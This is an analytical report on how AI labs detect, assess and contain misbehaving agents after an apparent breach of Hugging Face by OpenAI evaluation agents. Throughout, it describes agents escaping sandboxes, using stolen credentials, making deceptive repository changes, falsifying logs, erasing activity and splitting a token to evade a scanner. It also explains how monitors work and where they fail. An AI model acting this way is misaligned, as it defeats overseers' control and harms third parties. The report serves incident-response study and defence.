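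The escalation procedure will cover warnings from staff as well as from monitors. When a monitor raises an alert, OpenAI already expects the staff it pages to pause the activity by default if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. It has published no equivalent time limit for warnings from employees, so an engineer's report of something alarming in a transcript could go unanswered for longer than a monitor's alert.

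Team ownership will determine which security, safety and other staff must join a response. Ownership can lapse when a company reorganises. The Preparedness team owned the rules that OpenAI is now revising, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Whether or not OpenAI disbanded that team, responders need to know who to call now.

Decision rights will specify who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a return to normal. Approval to return to normal deserves particular attention because OpenAI's timeline does not identify who approved the restart of cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Many people can safely have the power to stop a run, since a mistaken pause usually wastes some computing time and causes a delay. Fewer people should be able to restart one, and they should not include the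 person whose release date depends on the run.

OpenAI also plans to set thresholds for training runs, to determine whether misaligned behaviour needs immediate containment, can be corrected during training or can wait until the next run. Much of the protocol was still planned when OpenAI announced it. The company has not published the severity levels or said which roles make each decision, so outsiders can't yet tell how the protocol would treat a borderline case.

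### A route for employees to get a case published

On 16 September OpenAI added a procedure for telling the public about cases in which models depart from their intended behaviour. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* also covers tracking and investigating these cases. Any employee can ask the safety and alignment teams to investigate a case and consider publishing it. According to Outlook India's *You Are Freed*, the technical staff must then establish what happened and what remains uncertain, and decide whether to publish, which facts they can share and whether anyone outside the company needs a private warning first.

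OpenAI assigns each case to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that the company aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. The third track covers larger investigations, mainly complicated cases that involve other organisations. It has no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

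The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said, when it launched the framework, that the Hugging Face attack would have gone onto the track without deadlines. The deadlines therefore apply to the milder cases. Some delay is reasonable, because an early announcement could reveal a software flaw before its maker has fixed it. OpenAI says it will try to publish an initial notice quickly even then. But the framework lets OpenAI decide how long a delay another company's security can justify, whether two days or two months.

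Even so, the framework improves on what came before. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it often held findings back until it had several to publish together. For example, one of the six cases it published with the framework involved a model that uploaded a user's material to public file-hosting services in October 2025 and again in January. The public learned of the October upload about eleven months after it happened.

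The larger benefit may be internal, because a researcher who sees agents sharing notes can now flag the case and trigger an investigation with deadlines. Technical staff still decide whether to publish. Employees they overrule can appeal to senior leadership, but this won't reassure someone who thinks senior leadership is the problem.

Containment also can't wait for the publication deadline. Six business days is more than a calendar week, and the July agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers less than four days after they first regained internet access. Someone has to escalate the same case as an incident while the safety and alignment teams consider what to publish.

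### What the law requires, and how soon

Governments have set their own deadlines. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the two American state laws use different definitions of the events they cover, so a single incident may fall under all, some or none of them.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
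| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
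| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident covered by the act | 72 hours |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The act requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the deadlines, and Meta declined to sign. The European Commission has been able to fine companies under these parts of the act since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

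The Hugging Face case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a deadline applies. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. If the EU code covered the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report was due by 25 July. But the AI Act mainly governs models that companies put on the market, and The Next Web pointed out that it may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI doesn't describe as internal-only, also took part, so an exemption for the internal model might not fully protect the company. It is even less clear whether a deadline applied when OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki, because nobody obviously suffered a security breach or serious harm.

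In California, the attack would have to count as a critical safety incident. It injured nobody, so it most plausibly fits the category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That category excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit, and it requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, which is different from deceiving OpenAI. Good lawyers and good alignment researchers could easily disagree about whether the agents' behaviour showed such a risk.

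Someone has to do that analysis in the first days, when the investigation is busiest. A lawyer can draft the report, but only the investigators know which model was involved, what harm it did and in what order things happened. Suppose two members of a seven-person investigation spend half of their first working week answering such questions. That takes five of the team's 35 working days, or a seventh of its capacity, before anyone has dealt with affected companies or the press. After the first report, signatories to the EU code update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

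A lab can reduce this burden by assigning one person to keep a single timeline of established facts and basing every report on it. This person needs enough technical knowledge to read the investigators' notes and should not be the incident commander, who will be busy running the response. The timeline would also help the investigation, since responders on different shifts need to know what the others have found.

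California's reporting period starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, which gives the company a reason to delay deciding that it has one. Under the EU code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm can be enough to start the reporting period, which weakens the incentive to wait. A lab that wants early warnings should let engineers raise an alarm without first deciding whether it has legal consequences.

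### Will staff still raise warnings?

These procedures all depend on people being willing to use them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the three fired researchers had described in public. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They did not describe the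 breach, because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

The researchers believe OpenAI's stated reasons for firing them were a pretext. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason the company gave was how he had communicated with METR, and that it offered no details and put nothing in writing. He thinks he was actually fired because he had warned for months that labs were losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the researchers also wrote to OpenAI's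 safety bodies, stating that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Outsiders can't tell from the available evidence whether the dismissals were justified. OpenAI may hold records that would justify them, and a company that opens its internal logs to outside investigators needs rules about what its staff pass on. But the researchers' accounts are specific, and OpenAI has answered them only in general terms. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a critical commentary, thezvi reports that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers, while those inside had not commented.

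What the remaining staff believe about a dismissal affects escalation about as much as what actually happened. The three dismissed employees wrote that communications about their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. That is their impression, and there are no public figures on whether employees have since raised fewer concerns. Still, if employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders, but not exactly what they did wrong, it is safest for them to avoid such contact altogether, and the company loses harmless conversations along with any harmful ones.

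OpenAI's January policy makes the uncertainty worse. It protects employees who report concerns in good faith to outside authorities such as regulators, the police and Congress, even without first telling the company. It also treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. OpenAI had invited METR in, but METR is a private organisation, so the protection for outside reporting doesn't clearly cover reports to it. Someone working with METR every day would have depended on whatever permission OpenAI had given for that work, and that permission isn't public.

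The dispute soon reached Congress, where twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and maintain OpenAI's pause on its models until independent oversight exists, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has said that it is finalising contracts with outside assessors who will work inside the company. Those contracts could specify which transcripts, logs and opinions staff may share with the assessors, and who can approve an exception during an incident.

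## Deciding whether a warning is credible enough to act on

Whoever can act on a warning has to judge its credibility, usually in a hurry and from incomplete records. A warning that is probably false can still justify pausing a training run if the pause causes little disruption and the possible harm is large. Moving staff or stopping all training is more disruptive and needs stronger evidence.

### Checking the evidence

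Responders should save the evidence first, because it can change while people argue about what it means. They need the full transcript, the system logs, and the exact versions of the model, its instructions and the software around it. OpenAI saved its package server's storage before the July rebuild, but its record of the second message board is less reliable. The copy METR studied dates from 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator control of the servers behind the board. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered their messages but couldn't rule it out.

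The next step is to record what happened separately from what it might mean. "The agent connected to an outside server at 14:05" is an observation, while "the agent tried to escape" is an interpretation. Summaries tend to blur the two. In one transcript from July, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. The AI model that METR used to summarise the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. METR's researchers considered the behaviour straightforwardly malicious, which someone reading only the summaries would have missed.

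Staff can then try to reproduce the behaviour. Success is strong evidence that the warning is true, but failure is weaker evidence against it than it may seem. Suppose staff think a warning is as likely to be true as false, and the behaviour, if real, appears in 5% of runs. Even if the fault were real, twenty runs would all be clean 36% of the time, so twenty clean runs should lower the probability that the warning is true only from 50% to about 26%.

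Testing a model may also change its behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so a test can exaggerate a problem as well as hide it. Sometimes nobody can attempt a reproduction. METR could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

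#### Innocent explanations

A model that prints what looks like a stolen password may only be repeating its training data. Responders can check the network logs for a connection and ask the supposed owner whether the password is genuine.

A faulty test is another common explanation. In OpenAI's runs of ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation behind the July attack, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of them are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Broken tasks therefore help explain why the agents looked for ways to cheat, but the warning wasn't a false alarm, because the agents did break into other systems. A warning is a false alarm only if the dangerous act didn't happen or was harmless. The on-call staff who let the run continue on 27 June had a good explanation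 of where the port sweep came from, but the sweep had still happened.

The logs may also be wrong. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that METR reviewed. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, often because its virtual computer had reset. Gaps and false entries can make a harmless run look alarming or hide an attack, so a damaged log is a reason to check other records before closing a case.

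METR checked for missing records with a simple method that other investigators could copy. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched its transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It estimated from this that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

#### Independent signals and interested parties

A second signal is most useful when it comes from a source that wouldn't go wrong in the same way as the first. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings on 20 July, the findings matched. This was strong evidence because a faulty monitor at OpenAI could not have produced Hugging Face's findings. For sensitive work, OpenAI now has an automated version of this check, which compares an agent's transcript with network logs and other records to determine whether to alert a person.

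Responders should also ask who has an interest in the answer. The people who built the model want it running again. Safety researchers and outside evaluators have an incentive to overstate the danger, since an alarming result draws attention to their work.

METR was unusually open about its possible biases. It took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. It also wrote that its wish not to discourage labs from inviting outsiders in had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The AI model it relied on for most of the reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack.

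All of this favours having more than one investigator, but it doesn't make METR's findings wrong. An investigator with no connection to OpenAI would have had no transcripts to read. METR has itself called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In the first hours, when no outsider is available, a lab can at least ask someone from another team to read the raw records and write down any disagreement.

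### How much a flag is worth

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if real failures are rare. Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 contains a serious failure, and that a monitor flags 90% of these runs and 1% of harmless ones. (These numbers are illustrative, as are the costs further on.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the credibility of a flag:

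(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08, or 8%.

It is easier to see why with whole runs:

| Out of 100,000 runs | Serious failure | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All runs | 100 | 99,900 |
| Runs that one monitor flags | 90 | 999 |
| Runs that two independent monitors both flag | 81 | 10 |

The monitor flags only 1% of harmless runs, but there are so many harmless runs that false flags outnumber true ones by eleven to one. Requiring a second, independent monitor of the same quality to flag the run too would remove nearly all the false flags. Of the 91 runs flagged by both monitors, 81 would be real failures, so the chance that a warning is real would rise to about 89%.

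The chance that a flag reflects a serious failure depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all runs that contain one. If 1 run in 10,000 contained a serious failure, a single flag would mean a less than 1% chance that the flagged run did. If 1 run in 100 did, the chance would be about 48%.

The base rate of misbehavior was probably high in the July evaluation. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, out of tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, so more than 1 agent in 100 was misbehaving. Nobody knew that figure on 8 July, but people at OpenAI had already seen agents misuse the same service, so they had good reason to take a flag on this evaluation more seriously than one on routine coding work.

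#### Why correlated flags add less

The jump from 8% to 89% depends on the two monitors making unrelated mistakes. Suppose both tend to wrongly flag the same kind of harmless run, such as one in which an agent discusses an attack but never carries it out. The second monitor might then flag half of the harmless runs that the first had flagged, rather than 1% of them. That would leave about 500 false flags beside the 81 true ones, and credibility would be only 14%. If the second monitor always gave the same result as the first, credibility would stay at 8%.

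Real monitors probably fall somewhere in between. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that labs often build monitors from their own internal models. A monitor may therefore share some of the habits of the model it is watching. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reviewing. Three copies of such a reviewer reading the same transcript would provide little more evidence than one. A network log or a phone call from the affected company would add much more.

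Correlated monitors can also miss the same failures, so several reassuring results may be worth no more than one.

#### Good numbers and uneasy testers

OpenAI had trouble weighing reassuring results in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic (it flattered users and agreed with them too readily), and OpenAI withdrew it within days. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical essay, attributes the sycophancy to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI listed training on those ratings as one of several changes that may have contributed.

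Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, according to the company's account the following month. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on these results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI gave its evaluation and user trial results too much weight. Evidence should change someone's mind about a warning only if it would look different depending on whether the warning was true. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy at the time, so its evaluations would probably have looked fine whether or not the model was sycophantic. The user trial was misleading, because people often enjoy flattery and a more flattering model might well score higher. The testers' impression was vague, but it was the only evidence that concerned the problem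 itself.

The vague impression in this case justified a few days of testing for flattery, which would have been much less disruptive than a public withdrawal. Such impressions are often wrong, though, and a lab that delayed every release because of one would release very little.

### When a doubtful warning justifies action

Let p be the credibility of a warning, C the cost of acting needlessly, and L the loss that acting would avert if the warning is true. Acting wastes C with probability 1 − p and averts L with probability p. It is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

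p > C / (C + L).

If a needless pause loses 1 unit and a justified one averts a loss of 50, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of a real failure is above 1/51, or about 2%. After a single flag from the monitor described above, that probability is 8%, well over the threshold. A lab that paused a run on every such flag would make about eleven needless pauses for each useful one, losing about 11 units to avert a loss of 50.

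Each possible action has its own threshold:

| Action | C | L | Act if credibility exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save the logs and a copy of the system | 0.01 | 5 | 0.2% |
| Pause one run | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Move ten people to the investigation | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Halt all training | 900 | 100 | 90% |

In this table, L is the additional loss an action prevents after the lab has taken the less disruptive steps above it. L is fairly low for halting all training because, once the lab has paused the suspect run, a general halt helps only if other runs have the same fault.

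If a single flag makes the warning 8% credible, the lab should save the logs and pause the run, but it shouldn't yet move ten people to the investigation. One or two people can look for a second signal. If they find an independent one and the credibility rises to 89%, moving the ten is clearly worthwhile. That is still just below the 90% threshold for halting all training, which is high because two flags on one run are weak evidence about the other runs. If staff then found the same behaviour in a second, unrelated model, L for a general halt might rise from 100 to 2,000, which would lower the threshold to 31%.

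Nobody can measure C or L precisely. In June, people at OpenAI could hardly have estimated the harm from a break-in at another company. But deciding whether to pause a run rarely requires a precise figure. At 8% credibility and with C at 1, a pause is worthwhile whenever L is above about 11, so an estimate of 50 could be four times too high without changing the decision. Estimates for moving staff require more care, because C depends on what those people would otherwise have been doing.

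The formula also leaves out time. If harm builds up slowly, a lab can wait for better evidence and lose little. But in July the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. If an investigator had spent those hours raising the credibility from 8% to 89%, the agents would already have had that access by the end.

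### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives staff 30 minutes to assess a severe alert. They should pause the activity unless they can "conclusively" determine in that time that the alert is false.

In June, the evaluation carried on because nobody had persuaded the on-call staff that it was dangerous. The new rule shifts the burden of proof, so a run stops unless someone can show that the alert is false. The rule doesn't give a probability, but if "conclusively" means 98% sure, staff let a run continue only when the warning's credibility has fallen to 2%, the threshold for a pause in the table above.

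OpenAI has applied similar reasoning to larger decisions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, then an upcoming model, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That goes further than the 30-minute rule because the people who want to continue would have to justify doing so even when there has been no alert.

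On July 19, the rule would have saved about five of the five and a half hours that responders took to begin shutting down the evaluation. But OpenAI's 30-minute target for issuing the alert is added to the rule's time limit, so agents could run for an hour or more before anyone pauses them.

A bigger weakness is that "false" is ambiguous. The June responders might have called the port sweep a false positive because they had traced it to a hacking test, in which case the rule would have changed nothing. The rule works only if staff have to show that no boundary was crossed. The deadline could make this worse, since a tired engineer with ten minutes left has a reason to accept the first plausible explanation. A lab could guard against this by having two people agree before a run continues, while letting either of them pause it alone.

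The model's written reasoning, which is the responders' main evidence, may also mislead them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. In July the agents were very open in their reasoning, even while they were planning to deceive the software that scored them. But the absence of anything suspicious in the written reasoning is weak grounds for declaring an alert false, especially if the network logs show something odd.

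### What monitoring costs in computing and attention

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. The share varies a lot between workloads, and the estimate excludes the computing that updates a model's weights during training. Monitoring at this scale is expensive, but finding a failure late can seriously disrupt work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

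OpenAI keeps the cost of monitoring down by working in stages. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a first stage of small detectors, cheap to run, that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. They are tuned to miss as little as possible, so they raise more false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If the reviewer still flags a problem, a third system reconstructs the whole episode and can run code to examine the evidence. For frontier reinforcement learning runs and OpenAI's internal coding agents, monitoring starts with the AI reviewer.

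OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the cheap detectors did not flag. This is worth the money because it lets the company estimate how much the detectors miss. If the reviewer found three real problems in the sample, the detectors would probably have missed about sixty in all.

Adding staff is harder than adding chips. Staff who see too many false alarms may develop alert fatigue and begin to answer slowly or dismiss alerts without looking properly. The best available figures on alert volume come from OpenAI's earlier monitoring of its internal coding agents, which IT Brief UK reported. Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of coding sessions. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, and none of the highest severity from real use.

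That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team can read carefully. The system flagged no more than about one session in 20,000. A monitor that flagged 1% of harmless sessions would have raised at least 200,000 alerts over the same period, or more than 1,300 a day, and no team could have kept up. These figures don't show whether staff wrongly dismissed any alerts. The number of alerts has probably grown since, because OpenAI now monitors far more training and testing.

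A low number of alerts can also mean that a monitor is missing things. A commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the same system, questioned the evidence that the monitor worked. It had caught everything that employees reported on their own, but the commenter thought this was a low bar and asked how it would do against attacks designed to evade it. Someone replied that a model would first have to think of such an attack, and that current models would probably reveal the plan in their reasoning. That is reasonable for now, but it depends on models continuing to write their plans down.

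#### Fewer alarms or fewer misses

A lab can always reduce false alarms by making a monitor less sensitive. Suppose the lab adjusts the monitor from the earlier example so that it flags only 0.1% of harmless runs but catches 70% of failures instead of 90%. Among 100,000 runs, total flags fall from 1,089 to 170. Each flag has a 41% chance of being real, but the monitor misses 20 more failures.

If staff pause a run after every flag, the stricter monitor avoids about 900 needless pauses, each counted as a loss of 1. It also misses 20 more failures, each counted as a loss of 50, or 1,000 in total, so the noisy monitor is slightly better. But this assumes that staff treat the thousandth alert as carefully as the first. If alert fatigue led them to dismiss three of the 90 real failures that the noisy monitor catches, they would lose another 150, and the stricter monitor would be better.

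Severity levels avoid some of this trade-off. Moderate alerts can wait for a reviewer during office hours, and only the most serious ones wake people up and start the 30-minute clock. But the June port sweep might not have looked serious enough to wake anyone.

### Would the new monitor have caught the July attack?

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, gave more detail on the company's claim that the new monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had replayed the recorded activity with those monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

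The claim is believable because the agents discussed their plans openly, so almost any monitor that read their reasoning would have had a good chance of catching them. But the replay, like the August estimate, benefited from hindsight. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, and no outsider had published a validation of it when the results came out.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached an outside website just after midnight UTC on 8 July, more than three days before they first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server. A lead of "more than 30 hours" fits the night of 9 July better, when an agent broke out of its virtual machine and then got past the network controls. If OpenAI means that escape, the alert would have come after agents had already run code inside a program that another organisation was hosting with the cloud company Modal. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's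 belief, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, that responders could have stepped in "well before our models were able to access external services".

Responders also have to be able to pick out a real alert from false ones. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on this evaluation, so a monitor that wrongly flagged even 1% of them would have given responders hundreds of false alarms to read alongside the real one. They would then have had to stop the run, which their colleagues had not done in June.

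A case from September is better evidence, because nobody knew about it in advance. During training, a model exploited a mistake in the DNS settings and reached the live internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning for 11 days. The company responded much faster than in July, but this is only one success, and it had spent two months learning to recognise this kind of behaviour.

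monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside a lab to find out how its monitors perform in less familiar cases. The evaluators would test specific claims, including whether monitors cover every internal use of a model, whether they would detect a rogue agent, and whether the monitors themselves are trustworthy. Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation behind the proposal, has a stake in the idea because it has announced a pilot with OpenAI. The most useful version would try attacks that the monitors' builders had never seen, and would count false alarms as well as correct detections.

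## Pausing or restricting a model before the facts are known

Once a warning is credible enough to act on, a lab has to decide how much to stop, from a single agent to all training. Broader steps prevent more harm if the warning is true, but they also stop more useful work, take longer to reverse and sometimes destroy evidence.

### A toolkit built for customers' models

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out an early and detailed version of a graded response, adapting incident response from cybersecurity to AI models. A lab can block particular users, limit how often people can use the model, remove capabilities or features, or forbid certain uses. The last resort is shutdown, which ranges from withdrawing the model from the market to destroying it.

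Labs can combine a rollback with exemptions for some customers. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company raises its hourly prompt limit, and criminals use the extra capacity to run agents. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services. This stops most of the misuse without cutting off people who depend on the model.

O'Brien and colleagues expected shutdowns to become harder as more businesses came to rely on AI. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, but neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it.

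The framework covers models that customers reach through an interface the developer controls. The failures of 2026 arose in training and internal testing, where there was no customer to block. A lab can still adapt most of the steps, for example by limiting how many agents it launches and how long each one works instead of limiting prompts. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason longer were more likely to join the July message board. A cap on reasoning would probably have reduced the problem, but it would also have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to find the most the models could do.

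Shutting down an internal model is easier in one respect than shutting down a public one, because no customer loses a service. But no customer will report misbehavior either, so the lab depends on its own monitors and staff to notice it.

### What each step costs

The table gives rough estimates for a model in training or internal testing.

| Step | Speed | Main cost | Undoing it | Evidence at risk |
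| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block an action or pause one session | Seconds, if automatic | One interrupted task | Easy | Little |
| Stop one evaluation or training run | Minutes to hours | Delay and unfinished results | Usually easy, from a saved copy | Temporary files and programs still in memory |
| Cut network access or tools | Minutes to hours | Every job that needs them stops | Moderate: staff must check each connection | Live traffic showing where agents send data |
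| Cancel credentials and rebuild a service | Hours to days | An outage for all its users | Slow | Files, accounts and messages on the old system |
| Lock the weights of a model family | Hours to days | Nobody can use or study the models | Easy while the lab holds the keys | The chance to reproduce the behaviour |
| Halt all training | Hours to days | Delay to most research | Slow: each job needs checking | Little, if staff save each run's state |
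| Delete the model | Hours | The whole investment in it | Impossible | The model itself |

Labs have started to automate the mildest step, which is stopping a single task or session. For its evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents pauses a single session and lets the user resume it if the alarm was false.

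Blocking individual actions doesn't always work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a scanner that blocked a model's command because it contained an authentication token. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them when the program ran. OpenAI's new monitor therefore looks at the whole sequence of actions.

Deleting the model is almost never a sensible first response, because locking the weights prevents nearly as much harm and the lab can still test the model later.

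### Copying the evidence first

As a side effect, the July repair cleared the message board, removing the most obvious sign of what the agents had been doing. The old notes were probably still in OpenAI's copy of the server's storage. They included methods for getting onto the internet, so anyone who had read them before the restart would have had a strong reason to postpone it. Copying evidence preserves it for the later investigation, but the copy can improve the decision to restart only if somebody reads it first.

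A responder who restarts a suspect machine can accidentally erase evidence. METR found that resetting an agent's virtual computer would have wiped recent activity from its transcript, and some agents tried to trigger resets for this reason. Responders often do better to disconnect the machine from the network, leave it running, and copy its memory before its disk. If an agent is still doing damage, though, they may have to stop it immediately and accept the loss of evidence.

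OpenAI handled the evidence better on 20 July. Responders disabled 311 of the repositories that agents had used for messages, and the company copied the main board that day. Responders also preserved the files in the agents' outside storage account during a controlled removal. Those files held credentials that helped link OpenAI's agents to the break-in, so deleting the files outright might have delayed that discovery.

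### OpenAI's containment, 19 to 29 July

OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| 19 July | Began stopping runs of ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation |
| 20 July | Blocked new ExploitGym runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began cutting the research sandboxes off from outside networks |
| By 23 July | Staff reported that all work with the main research model's family had stopped; OpenAI locked the family's weights |
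| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) from the same family |

Stopping the evaluation took extra time because responders had to end the active runs and separately prevent new ones from starting. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt evaluations across the company by task or type of agent.

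The entries for 23 and 25 July are hard to reconcile, because if all work with the family had stopped by 23 July, little should have been left to stop two days later. Perhaps the earlier report was incomplete, or the later order mainly affected derived models. In either case, derived models may have kept training for up to six days after the alert.

The checkpoint found on 29 July is more worrying, because a lab can't restrict access to a copy it doesn't know about. A day earlier, OpenAI (2026) had announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. The announcement may have been accurate about that model, since the extra checkpoint could have been a different model from the same family. Still, a related model had remained available for ten days after the alert. A register of every checkpoint, its location and the model it came from would have made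 the search much quicker.

Anthropic had a similar problem with evaluation records. Its July search missed some transcripts of tests in which Claude had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in those transcripts. A first search is likely to miss something, so a lab should plan a second one before declaring an incident contained.

OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the break-in. This was defensible because customers' versions have more safeguards, but it also fits the prediction that labs would be more reluctant to withdraw a widely used model.

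On 19 July, agents running on another internal model, a relative of OpenAI's then upcoming model Astra, regained administrator access to the package server. It is unclear from OpenAI's report whether this model was part of the family that the company locked.

### Restarting one workload at a time

The restart of 7 July covered OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations as a group and apparently depended only on the repair of the server.

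After 20 July, OpenAI was much more careful. It paused research use of its most capable models wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then "worked through each workload individually" (a workload is a single job, such as an evaluation or training run) to decide what could resume. The conditions for resuming covered the workload's isolation, network access, instructions, monitoring and human review. Even lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations did not resume automatically.

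This took weeks, and on 18 August many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. After the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the company held back its largest planned run for longer to gather more evidence about alignment from smaller runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the largest run restarted on 28 August and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

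Reviewing each workload separately is slow, but it avoids the main mistake of 7 July, when a whole class of tests was cleared because one server had been repaired. It also lets harmless work resume early. However, reviewers facing a long queue may start approving jobs by habit.

Anthropic also restarted in stages after pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most resumed under a new classifier, while some had to wait for human review. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to have the model try to escape the sandbox before a test begins, under close supervision and without internet access. It also asks them to check that the tasks are solvable.

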